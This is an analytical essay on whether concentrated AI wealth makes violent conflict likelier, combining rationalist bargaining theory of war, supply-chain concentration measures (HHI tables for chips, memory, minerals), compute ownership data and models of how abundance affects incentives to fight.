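# Concentrated AI wealth and the arrangements that limit conflict

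## The argument, and why rivals usually settle instead of fighting

Artificial intelligence may create a great deal of wealth, and a small number of companies and governments may collect much of it. AI wealth means the income and assets that come from AI systems and from the chips, data centers and platforms they run on. Some stages in the supply of AI are chokepoints, which one or a few actors control and users cannot avoid. Whoever controls a chokepoint can often earn rent, which is income beyond what it takes to keep a resource in its present use. Some researchers fear that such concentration would upset the balances that now keep rivals from fighting. Conflict here means violence or the credible threat of it, within or between states.

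The fear draws on several separate fields, and it is easier to judge as five premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will create great wealth.
2. Much of that wealth will be rent, which a few actors will collect at a few points.
3. People can capture those rents by force or by political power.
4. Federalism, market competition and deterrence hold because income and power are dispersed.
5. Concentration erodes that dispersal faster than institutions adapt.

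Therefore conflict becomes likelier.

### Where the premises come from

The first premise comes from work on AI and economic growth. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the total cognitive labor of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than human cognitive labor. Once the AI total rivals the human total, they expect a century of technological progress in less than a decade, followed by an industrial expansion in which output could double every few years or even months. The argument requires only that AI wealth be large enough to be worth fighting over, which could be true even if these forecasts are wrong by a wide margin.

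The evidence for the second premise is about market structure. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares the layers of the AI supply chain on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of squared percentage market shares, which runs from near 0 for many small firms to 10,000 for a single one. Usage of frontier models scores about 1,150. The machines that print the most advanced chips score about 10,000, because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of them. So the supply chain is concentrated, but mostly upstream of the AI companies that get the attention. A firm can also dominate a market without earning much rent from it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a more general reason to expect rents, arguing that if labor's share of income shrinks a lot, most income will come from owning capital and land unless governments redistribute it.

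Research on oil, minerals and civil war supports the third premise, as does newer writing on how AI could help someone seize a state. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe insiders, foreign hackers or sitting leaders taking over an automated military. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) shows why a chokepoint would be worth holding. It models bargaining between humans and AI systems, but one result applies to any buyer and seller. If a buyer can get the same input from several identical suppliers, competition leaves each supplier no better off than if it had made no deal. Leverage therefore belongs to whoever controls something the buyer cannot get elsewhere. This explains why someone might be tempted to capture a chokepoint such as a chip plant, but not whether the plant would keep working for them afterward.

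The fourth premise comes from political science. The economist Christopher Blattman argues for it in *Why We Fight*. According to the New York Journal of Books' review, the book argues that a stable society has many centers of power, and that dividing power and holding decision-makers accountable lowers each of the main risks of war.

The fifth comes from writers on AI governance. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that faster technology does not make people deliberate faster or change institutions' fixed schedules, so law and social norms, which already lag behind technology, would fall further behind. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds a military version, in which rival states attack first to prevent a concentration of power they see coming.

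Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion does not automatically follow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. The first premise may even count against the conclusion. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that shared abundance could encourage cooperation, because a modest share of enormous wealth can be worth more than a large share of present wealth. The argument still needs an explanation of why people with a lot to lose would fight over AI wealth when they could divide it. Theorists of war have worked on that question for decades.

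### The puzzle of costly war

War destroys lives and property, so whatever the outcome, both sides would have done better to agree on it beforehand without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) set out to explain why leaders sometimes fail to reach such a deal.

A small example shows why the deal should exist. Two rivals, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and each side loses 10 in the fighting. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. These add up to 80 rather than 100 because the two sides lose 20 between them by fighting. A should accept any share above 50, and B should accept any share above 30, which leaves up to 70 for A. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better than war for both.

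Fearon calls this set of deals the bargaining range. If the prize is scaled to 1, A's probability of winning is *p*, and the two sides' costs are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

The width of the range is the sum of the two costs and does not depend on *p*. If A's chance of winning were 0.8, the range would run from 70 to 90. B would get much less but would still rather settle. Lopsided power therefore does not by itself cause war, which is a problem for a simple version of the AI argument, though it may cause a bad peace. Mohseni stresses that bargaining guarantees each party only what it would get if the talks failed, so both sides may accept a peaceful deal that leaves the weaker one with less than it had before they began dealing with each other. People who lost out to concentrated AI wealth in that way would have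 a serious grievance, but there might still be no conflict.

Fearon's result assumes that the rivals don't enjoy gambling for its own sake, that the prize is divisible, and that each state acts like a single rational person. The last assumption is doubtful here. Fearon sets aside cases where leaders collect the gains of war while soldiers and citizens bear its costs, though he thinks such cases are very important in practice. Suppose war costs A 10, but A's leader personally feels only 2 of that. He will hold out for 58, and the range of acceptable deals shrinks to between 58 and 70. An unaccountable leader leaves less room for a deal, but some room remains unless he gains something from the war itself.

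Blattman argues in the Modern War Institute's *The Five Reasons Wars Happen* that war is an unusual breakdown of very strong incentives for peace. Most rivals settle, so an explanation of any particular war has to identify what prevented a settlement.

### Three ways a bargain can fail

Fearon offers three candidates: private information, commitment problems and indivisible stakes.

Private information matters when each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, and has reasons to hide or exaggerate them. Russia and Japan in 1904 are a clear example. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at even. If "almost certain" means a probability of 0.9, in the example above Russia holds out for 80 of the 100 and Japan for 40, and no division satisfies both. Japan had better intelligence and knew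 more about its own recent military reforms, and it would have gained by convincing the Russians of this. But the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining the war plan would have spoiled the plan.

This type of failure could easily arise over AI. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, notes that it is hard to measure what AI systems can do. He is writing about war between humans and AI, but two governments assessing each other's strength would face the same difficulty. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of pervasive uncertainty about the balance of power. Intentions can be just as hard to judge. In the games that *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts from earlier models of war, the leading state knows whether it would use a decisive advantage to override its rival's sovereignty, but the rival has to guess. A leading state that would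 hold back needs some way to prove it.

Still, the harm in these cases comes from secrecy rather than concentration. Outsiders might find it easier to count compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, in a few huge data centers than in thousands of small ones. There are also limits to what private information can explain. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis took an opponent's firmness as a sign that their own side was more likely to lose. Powell (2006) adds in *War as a Commitment Problem* that fighters learn a lot about each other in the first few years of a war. Yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, and 39 lasted at least ten, so something other than private information must have kept them going.

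Powell's answer is the commitment problem, in which both sides can see a deal they prefer to fighting, but at least one of them cannot bind itself to keep it. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers a quiet life to an open gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone. Repeated dealings do not help either, because the loser of the first encounter would not survive to a second.

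In the running example, suppose a surprise attack by A raises its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.75, while a surprise attack by B cuts A's chance to 0.45. Attacking first is then worth 65 to A and 45 to B, a total of 110, but there is only 100 to share. Both sides would still prefer some deals to war, but none is self-enforcing, because under any split at least one side would do better by attacking first. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often been large enough to cause a war by itself. He observes that even in July 1914, leaders did not reason that one side would always want to attack. He thinks it more plausible that such advantages narrow the range of workable deals and make other problems harder to solve.

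A government asked to give up part of its AI supply is in a situation closer to Finland's in 1939. The Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defense of Leningrad. The islands were worth little in themselves, but the Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the new position to press for more. A costly war followed that both sides had wanted to avoid. Handing over a stake in a chokepoint also changes the terms of every later negotiation.

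Powell shows that these cases, along with coups and long civil wars, have a common structure. The parties share a stream of benefits over time and cannot bind themselves to future divisions of it. Each can use force to lock in a share, though this destroys some of the total, and their relative strength is changing. The side that is growing stronger has to offer the side that is strong today enough to keep it from fighting. It can offer everything it has now plus a promise about later, but once it is the stronger side it will want to break the promise. Bargaining fails if strength shifts within one round by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the total to be divided minus what the two sides could each secure by force. In the running example the surplus is 20. The best-known result is preventive war, in which a declining state attacks while it still can, but the same logic applies within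 a country.

Suppose a ruler depends on his generals and is building an automated army. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even dictators now rely on supporters who can desert them, and that drones and robots designed to obey would end this reliance. The ruler would gladly promise the generals a comfortable future, but they can see that he will have no reason to keep the promise once the machines are ready. Powell's reasoning implies that the time for a coup is before then.

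Premise 5 is a claim of this type, and it depends on speed. If AI wealth concentrated slowly, rivals could adjust the terms between them along the way. Supporting the premise therefore requires evidence that power is shifting quickly, which data on who owns what at a single moment cannot provide.

Fearon finds indivisible stakes the least convincing of the three explanations. His example is the dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which set off the Franco-Prussian War. A throne can't be divided, but rivals can pay each other, link one issue to another, take turns or draw lots. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and Mafia families have shared out construction contracts by lottery. Alternating kings would have been possible in principle, but domestic politics ruled it out.

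Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. War over an indivisible prize amounts to a lottery in which both sides also suffer losses from fighting. A and B could instead hold a lottery with the same odds and no fighting, which would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, compared with 50 and 30 from war. But the loser might refuse to hand over the prize. On this view there are only two basic reasons for war. Dropping indivisibility as a separate reason seems to matter little for the AI case, because income and computing time divide easily, though sole control of the most capable system might not.

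### Disputes that are not conflict

Powell compares the lottery to arbitration. Two companies in a contract dispute will prefer an arbitrator to an expensive trial if their chances are about the same in both, but only if the loser cannot reject the ruling. An antitrust case, like a civil war, is a costly failure to agree, and Fearon notes that his analysis of war exactly parallels economists' work on why parties to a lawsuit fail to settle before trial.

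The argument about AI wealth is about violent conflict. Lawsuits, elections and regulatory disputes can be bitter and can move enormous sums without being conflict in this sense. Blattman draws the same line between normal politics, however polarized, and "bargaining through bloodshed." Goldstein defines war as large-scale, violent and sustained. Conflict is a wider category that also includes a coup that ends in an afternoon or a threat of invasion that succeeds without a shot.

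A dispute becomes a conflict when somebody uses or threatens violence to get around the procedure for settling it. The possibility of force in the background isn't enough, since police stand behind every court order. An AI company that sues over an export license is in a dispute, as is a losing candidate who demands a recount. A governor who sends armed officers to keep federal agents out of a data center has started a conflict, and so has a losing candidate who calls on the army.

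A rise in lobbying or litigation over AI profits would be evidence that people care about the money, but not that violence had become more likely. It could also mean that the courts were settling disputes as they should.

### What conflict-limiting arrangements do

A conflict-limiting arrangement is an institution or a balance of power that increases the losses from fighting, reduces what the winner gains, or makes promises more credible.

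Raising the cost of fighting or shrinking the prize lets rivals be more overconfident and still reach a deal. In the running example, where fighting costs each side 10, the two sides can be overconfident by a combined 20 percentage points before the bargaining range disappears. That limit rises to 40 points if fighting costs each side 20, or if the costs stay at 10 and the prize is halved to 50. Credibility removes a different reason to fight. A sheriff in the gunslingers' town doesn't change their tempers or their aim, but each can now rely on the other's promise, so neither has to shoot first.

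Four arrangements matter most for AI wealth. One is federalism, which divides authority between a central government and regional governments that have their own powers, officials and revenue. Whoever captures the central government therefore gains less, and a central leader who wants to coerce a region faces a government that can resist.

In a competitive market, buyers, including governments, can switch suppliers. Mohseni's reasoning about chokepoints implies that a supplier has little leverage if buyers can replace it, so there is less leverage for anyone to seize or abuse.

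Deterrence prevents an attack by convincing the potential attacker that the attack would fail or bring unbearable retaliation. It works mainly by increasing what each side expects to lose by fighting, and Fearon shows that an advantage to striking second widens the range of deals that both sides will keep.

A ruler who needs his citizens' taxes, work and service as soldiers and officials has some reason to keep his word and avoid repression if citizens can withhold these things. Writers on the "intelligence curse" fear that income from AI would free rulers from this need.

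These arrangements do not guarantee peace. The great powers of 1914 traded heavily with one another, as the New York Journal of Books' review recalls, but they still went to war and wrecked their own prosperity. Trade had made war more damaging for them, but it had not made Russia's promises about the Balkans believable to German and Austrian leaders, who expected Russia to keep growing stronger.

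## How concentrated AI wealth is, and where

Concentrated AI wealth can mean four things. A few firms or countries may produce most of what AI needs, control who gets to use it, or earn most of the profit. Or most of the assets may be in a few places. Any of these can be true without the others, and the argument about conflict depends on which are true.

Several companies and countries share the production, profit and control of a single AI chip. Nvidia, an American company, designs it. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes it with ASML's machines and adds memory that probably comes from South Korea. Microsoft buys the finished chip, puts it in a data center and rents it to OpenAI, whose customers may live anywhere. Production happens in Taiwan, Nvidia takes much of the profit, and Microsoft decides from day to day who uses the chip. The US government decides whether Nvidia may export it.

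A country's role in the AI supply chain can look larger or smaller depending on whether one counts the companies headquartered there or the operations on its territory. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) links companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the supply chain, but operations on Swiss territory to only one. Vietnam has one position through its companies and four through its territory, including chip assembly and testing. Having a headquarters or operations in a country does not by itself give its government control.

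Counting suppliers by headquarters can make a supply chain look safer than it is. US chipmakers buy about $27 billion of equipment and materials a year, and 95% of it comes from companies based in the United States, Europe and Japan. But factories in those regions make only 68% of it, according to industry association figures reported in Liang and Wang (2026), *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests*. At least 27% of these goods therefore come from companies based in the United States or a friendly country but are made outside all three regions.

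The widest gap may be between profits and benefits. Suppose 100 million people each pay $20 a month for an AI system that is worth $100 a month to them. Together they gain $8 billion a month, while the seller takes in $2 billion and passes much of that to its own suppliers. A few firms could therefore earn all the profit from AI while most of the benefit went to users. No one's accounts record the $8 billion, so profit figures omit it. They also omit losses, such as the wages of a translator whom the system replaced.

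### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of concentration in production is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of squared percentage shares. Three firms with shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent give 3,600 + 900 + 100 = 4,600. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about 2.2. US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800, which corresponds to between five and six equal-sized firms. Their earlier guidelines, from 2010, set the threshold at 2,500.

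The table gives the main scores from Akimitsu's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in August 2026, with the equal-sized equivalents worked out from them.

| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Equal-sized equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 firms |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 firms |
| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 firms |
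| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 firms |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 firms |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 firm |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 8,100 | 1.2 countries |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1 country |

High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory beside an AI processor, and advanced packaging joins the two into a working chip. Lithography prints the circuits. Some chips need tiny amounts of the metal gallium.

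Only the first two layers fall below the American threshold. Several of the high scores are the square of the leader's share, because Akimitsu ignores small participants whose shares his sources do not list individually. That makes those scores lower bounds, but the error is small. Even if a single rival had the other 10% of advanced packaging, the index would rise only from 8,100 to 8,200.

The figure for models is much less certain. It comes from one day in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many companies' models. It excludes people who use ChatGPT directly. Customers who use such a service to choose among suppliers probably also spread their business more evenly than most, so the true figure could be much higher.

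Even a layer with many competing firms can be concentrated by country. Chinese organizations released 48% of the frontier models in the paper's sample for 2025, and American ones released 41%, which makes the HHI by country about 4,000. The HHI by developer was about 490, equivalent to about 20 organizations with equal shares. The relevant measure depends on who might use the power. A customer who dislikes one American supplier can switch to another, but switching does not help a foreign government that fears an order from Washington to all of them.

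Use and income can diverge too, because giving a model away attracts users but earns little. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, drew about 66% of the activity on OpenRouter in July. Yet China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

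The table gives no HHI for electricity because the obstacle there is the wait to connect to the grid, not a dominant seller. A new American power plant typically waits about five years for permission to connect, up from under two in 2008. The officials and grid operators who run the queue have real control over who can build a data center, though they earn none of the profit.

### Losing an input, and paying more for it

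Akimitsu argues that the main danger from the most concentrated inputs to AI is losing the supply, rather than the high prices that monopolists normally charge. If an input makes up a share *θ* of a product's cost, a 1% rise in its price raises that cost by about *θ* × 1%. Suppose gallium is 0.1% of the cost of a chip. If its price rises tenfold, the chip costs only 0.9% more. But if a manufacturer needs gallium and cannot get any, it cannot make the chip. The supplier's leverage therefore comes from its ability to refuse to sell. China has required licenses for gallium exports since 2023.

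The shortage of finished chips has had a similar effect on a larger scale. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes chip production as a binding constraint on how fast companies can add compute. New factories take years to build, so in the short run, offering more money mostly changes who gets the chips.

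The argument about price works less well for memory. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the component cost of leading AI chips at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. If its price doubled, the component cost of a chip would rise by 63%. Packaging fell from 19% to 15% of the cost over the same period. TSMC has nearly all of the packaging business, while three firms compete in memory, but chip designers spend about four times as much on memory. A market's HHI alone is therefore a poor guide to how much is spent in it.

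The concentration in minerals is mostly man-made. Akimitsu compares the HHI for reserves, mining and refining, and it rises at each step for every mineral with data on all three. For graphite, it rises from 1,833 for reserves to 6,114 for mining and 8,649 for refining. China has 32% of the world's graphite reserves but processes 93% of the graphite. Cobalt is the clearest case of concentrated ore, with half the reserves in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but China refines 79% of the cobalt with only about 1% of the reserves.

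Gallium has no ore of its own. Bauxite, the ore of aluminum, contains traces of it, which refineries can recover while turning the bauxite into alumina. Western countries refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium. Existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield about five times as much gallium as the world now produces.

When a chokepoint is man-made rather than the result of a country's ore deposits, others can build an alternative, but this takes years, not months. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan each stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese gallium appeared, and a potential new producer has to worry that Chinese companies will undercut it too. A synthetic substitute may not help either, because China also produces more than 90% of battery-grade synthetic graphite.

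### Who earns the money

Nvidia provides the clearest evidence on profit. For the three months to October 25, 2026, it reported revenue of $115.8 billion, about double the year before. Data centers brought in $107.6 billion of that. Operating income was $77.5 billion, or 67% of revenue, and net income was $65.3 billion.

Some of this is surely rent, but the accounts do not show how much. If rivals had forced prices down until Nvidia's operating margin was 30%, still high for a manufacturer, and it had sold the same number of chips, its costs would still have been $38.3 billion and its revenue would have been $54.7 billion. Its operating income would have been $16.4 billion, about $61 billion less than it earned. That $61 billion is a rough estimate of the rent in a single quarter. It may be too high, since investors also expect a reward for research that could have failed.

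China's position in gallium, by contrast, gives it leverage but very little income. The world produced about 909 tonnes of primary gallium in 2025. If it all sold for $1,000 a kilogram, it would bring in about $0.9 billion, less than Nvidia takes in on an average day. The leverage may be enough for a government that wants to hurt a rival, but a group that wants to get rich by capturing a chokepoint would learn little from a ranking by concentration (HHI).

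Further down the chain, the published figures mostly measure spending. The Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, expects America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2% of US GDP. It expects companies and governments worldwide to spend almost $1 trillion on data centers. By a narrower measure in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%. Capital spending by hyperscalers, the largest data center builders, has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

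This money is income for Nvidia, TSMC and construction firms, but a cost for the companies that spend it. Those companies will earn rent only if customers later pay them more than they spent. Model developers are in a similar position. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. A developer can be famous and growing fast while most of what its users pay goes to the companies that rent it computers.

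Nvidia returned $28.1 billion during the quarter to its shareholders, who include pension funds and ordinary savers. A few executives decide what to do with the company's profit, but many more people share in it. The profit therefore looks less concentrated to someone counting the rich than to someone looking for a point where a government could divert the money.

### Who owns the compute, and where it stands

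Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan before shipping them, so researchers can use customs records to trace where the chips go. From such records, Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article on the same research. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but its chips are weaker on average, partly because of export controls.

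Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about 25%, while Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and any computers that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggled chips could raise China's total substantially, but probably not close to the American one.

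On these shares, ownership of AI compute is much more concentrated by country than by company. If the other four hyperscalers split their 46% evenly, they and Google contribute about 1,150 to an HHI of ownership. An uneven split would raise that to no more than about 1,700, because none of the four owns more than Google. By this measure, ownership is only moderately concentrated, and no single company comes close to controlling the world's AI compute. If owners are grouped by nationality, the American 71% alone contributes 5,041, and the US government has legal authority over the companies that hold that share.

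Owning compute is also different from using it. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from cloud companies, and Epoch AI thinks that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers, though their share may grow much larger within a few years. A cloud company can refuse to renew a developer's contract, which gives it some control over the developer. But the cloud company has spent enormous sums on data centers that earn nothing when idle, and its larger customers can turn to other providers.

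Compute is spread over more sites than these national shares might suggest. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) describes a list of more than 60 of the largest AI data centers, only three of them in China. Together they account for roughly 27% of the AI compute deployed worldwide, even though the list includes some still under construction. Most AI compute must therefore be elsewhere, presumably in smaller data centers. Stanford HAI (2026), an AI research institute, counts 5,427 data centers of all sizes in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country.

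According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, only 32 countries host data centers suited to advanced AI development, and American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centers that other organizations use for AI work. People in the other countries can still use AI over the internet, but their governments have no such data centers to tax or switch off.

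### Concentration and market power

Many economists would object to inferring power from an HHI. A firm may have a large share because it is better than its rivals, and it may be unable to raise its price if newcomers can enter easily or its customers are powerful. The HHI also depends on how the market is defined. In the United States, product markets became more concentrated nationally between 1990 and 2014 but less concentrated locally, as the same chains opened in more towns and competed with one another there.

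Akimitsu replies that he has drawn each market around a single step that users can neither skip nor replace. Only ASML's machines can print the most advanced chips, so that market's score of 10,000 does not come from a badly chosen boundary. Where a market could be drawn broadly or narrowly, as with cloud computing, he uses the broader version, which gives a lower score.

This answer on boundaries is good for lithography and packaging, but less convincing for finished AI chips, where he reports that one firm has about 86% of the market. Stanford HAI puts Nvidia at just over 60% of total computing capacity, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. Much of the difference probably comes from what each figure counts, since Google and Amazon design chips largely for their own data centers. Those chips are still alternatives to Nvidia's, even if few customers can buy them.

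The reply also barely addresses the point about powerful customers, and Akimitsu accepts that a high market share does not necessarily bring the ability to raise prices. Nvidia's four or five largest customers made up about half of its data center revenue between 2024 and 2026, as Epoch AI notes from the company's disclosures. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of its products in the latest quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of its stock market filing. If these customers had more bargaining power than Nvidia, it would be unlikely to keep 75 cents of every dollar of sales after production costs. This margin, rather than the HHI, suggests that Nvidia's high share does come with market power.

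The objection is stronger for minerals. China's 99% share of gallium is a whole country's share, and the producers there may compete with one another and earn little. They won the market by selling at low prices. The score describes the political power the Chinese state has through withholding licenses, which may bring in no money.

### The concentration that premise 2 needs

Premise 2 is that much AI wealth will be rent and that a few actors will collect it at a few points. Because this is a claim about who earns the rent, high scores for production do not establish it, as gallium shows, and neither do maps of data centers. Control matters more for premise 3, which is about whether somebody else can capture the rent.

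The evidence on earnings is strong for only one part of the industry, AI chips, at one moment. Nvidia is collecting rent on a scale that few companies have ever matched, and its largest customers are a handful of other American firms. Some of that rent depends on the present chip shortage, so much of it could disappear if more chip factories open or rivals catch up. The hyperscalers would probably gain first, because they would pay less for chips. They might pass the savings on to model developers and users, or keep them, in which case the rent would move from one small group of American companies to another.

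The evidence that AI wealth in general is concentrated is much weaker. Hyperscalers and model developers are still spending heavily in the hope of later profits, and nobody has a good measure of how much users gain. If AI becomes as productive as assumed in premise 1, most of the wealth will come from using it across the economy, and we can't tell from today's accounts who will collect it. The American position is easier to establish. Most of the compute is in the United States, American companies own most of it, and the largest known rent goes to an American company. A single government could therefore tax or redirect much of the income, even if the companies kept competing hard with one another.

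## Whether greater wealth raises or lowers the incentive to fight

Greater wealth gives rivals more to gain by fighting, but it can also make them comfortable enough to avoid the risk. If AI creates great wealth, both could happen at once. Which effect is stronger depends largely on what potential fighters could earn in peaceful work, and AI may change those earnings as much as it changes the amount of wealth at stake.

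### The case that abundance brings peace

The technologist Eric Drexler argued in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018) that fighting over resources will look foolish once AI can multiply them a thousandfold. In a 2024 essay of the same title, he compares two rivals who each hold half of a total of 1. If the total grows by 50% and one rival takes 90% of the new total, the other's holdings fall from 0.5 to 0.15, so it has good reason to resist. If the total grows a thousandfold and is split the same way, the other rival ends up with 100, which is 200 times what it started with.

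The greedy rival also gains less than it seems to, because extra wealth matters less to people who already have a lot. Drexler models this with logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of wealth adds the same satisfaction, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 adds as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

A simple gamble shows how strong this effect can be. Measure wealth in units of what each side has today, and let AI raise the total to *X*. Each side can accept a secure half, worth ln(*X*/2), or fight. The winner gets all of *X* and the loser stays at 1, which is worth ln 1 = 0. If the chance of winning is *p*, fighting is worth *p* × ln *X*, so a side should fight only if

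*p* > ln(*X*/2) / ln *X*.

The required chance of winning is about 70% when *X* is 10 and 90% when *X* is 1,000. Evenly matched rivals are well below both thresholds, so they would not fight. A side with a 95% chance would still reject an equal split, but its rival could offer it more than half. Under linear utility, where every extra dollar is worth the same, the required chance is 44% when *X* is 10 and just under 50% when *X* is 1,000. So the argument depends on people caring less and less about additional wealth.

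The incentive to fight also depends on what happens to the loser. In the example, the loser stays at today's level while the winner grows rich, so losing becomes worse relative to a settlement as *X* rises. If the loser instead received 1% of the total, the required chance of winning would be about 85% for any *X*, because logarithmic utility responds only to proportions. A war that destroyed what the rivals already own would make peace more attractive, and Drexler counts global destruction among the possible losses.

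The argument also holds only if the rivals make one big decision. Suppose instead that total wealth doubles nine times, from 2 to about 1,000, and the rivals choose each time whether to settle or fight. At each doubling, a side can double its present holdings by settling or quadruple them by winning, so a 50% chance of winning is enough to justify a fight. Drexler concedes in a footnote that a series of small decisions differs from a single decision about a transformation. Leaders may see an AI boom coming, but they will probably face a long run of choices about chip exports, data centers and weapons, each with a fairly modest prize.

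### Status, territory, security and ideology

Some prizes do not grow with the economy. Economists call a good positional if its value depends on having more of it than other people. If each side cares only about the ratio of its wealth to its rival's, total wealth does not affect the incentive to fight, which is the same when *X* is 1,000 as when it is 10.

Drexler replies that growth can make everyone richer without changing the ranking. In an example from his 2018 talk, billionaires stay on top and build starships, while the global poor have only orbital spacecraft. This might satisfy people who are content with their present rank. It is less reassuring if AI changes the ranking, which would happen if most of the new wealth went to a few companies and one or two governments. Drexler also accepts that a desire for power over other people remains a problem.

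The supply of land is fixed too, though Drexler thinks fighting over the South China Sea would look absurd in a future of great abundance. That is plausible for fishing grounds and oil fields, since AI could provide the same income in other ways. But Finland refused to give up nearly worthless islands in 1939 because of what Stalin might do next. People who think of a province as part of their homeland may also refuse any payment for it.

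A more serious difficulty is that the gamble assumes the half a side gets by settling is secure. Suppose a side sees only a 50% chance that its rival will respect the deal, and expects to be left with 1 if the rival breaks it. When *X* is 1,000, the settlement is worth half as much as before, and a 45% chance of winning is enough to justify a fight. This is the commitment problem again, and greater wealth does not solve it. Drexler agrees in a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*: "Radical abundance addresses motivation; it doesn't address security." He hopes that AI will make it cheap to build defenses that are useless for attack, and will let rivals check on each other without exposing their secrets.

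Abundance would not end quarrels over religion or forms of government either. Drexler thinks competition for land underlies many of these hatreds, but that they have become partly independent of it and would outlast it. A ruler who wants to spread a faith or destroy a rival system might see AI wealth mainly as a way to pay for a war.

### How hard rivals fight

The gamble takes the odds of winning as given, but rivals can improve their odds by arming. Economists study this with contest models, which Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, survey. In a simple version, two equal sides compete for a prize *V*. They put in effort *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub>, which could be numbers of soldiers. Each unit of effort costs *w*, the wage a fighter could earn elsewhere. A side's chance of winning equals its share of total effort, so side 1 expects to gain

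*V* × *e*<sub>1</sub> / (*e*<sub>1</sub> + *e*<sub>2</sub>) − *w* × *e*<sub>1</sub>.

It adds soldiers until one more would raise its expected winnings by exactly *w*. Differentiating with respect to *e*<sub>1</sub> gives the condition

*V* × *e*<sub>2</sub> / (*e*<sub>1</sub> + *e*<sub>2</sub>)² = *w*.

Because the sides are alike, they choose the same effort *e*. The left-hand side becomes *V*/(4*e*), and so

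*e* = *V* / (4*w*).

| Prize (*V*) | Wage (*w*) | Effort by each side | Cost to each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 25 | 250 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 250 | 250 |

If the prize grows tenfold and the wage stays at 1, effort rises from 25 to 250. This is the prize effect, in which conflict rises when there is more to win by force. If the wage then also grows tenfold, effort falls back to 25. This is the opportunity-cost effect, in which conflict falls when peaceful work pays potential fighters more.

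Growth that workers share fully therefore leaves the armies the same size. The two sides together still use up half the prize, because each soldier now costs ten times as much. The prize includes only wealth that somebody could take by force, which may be much less than all AI wealth.

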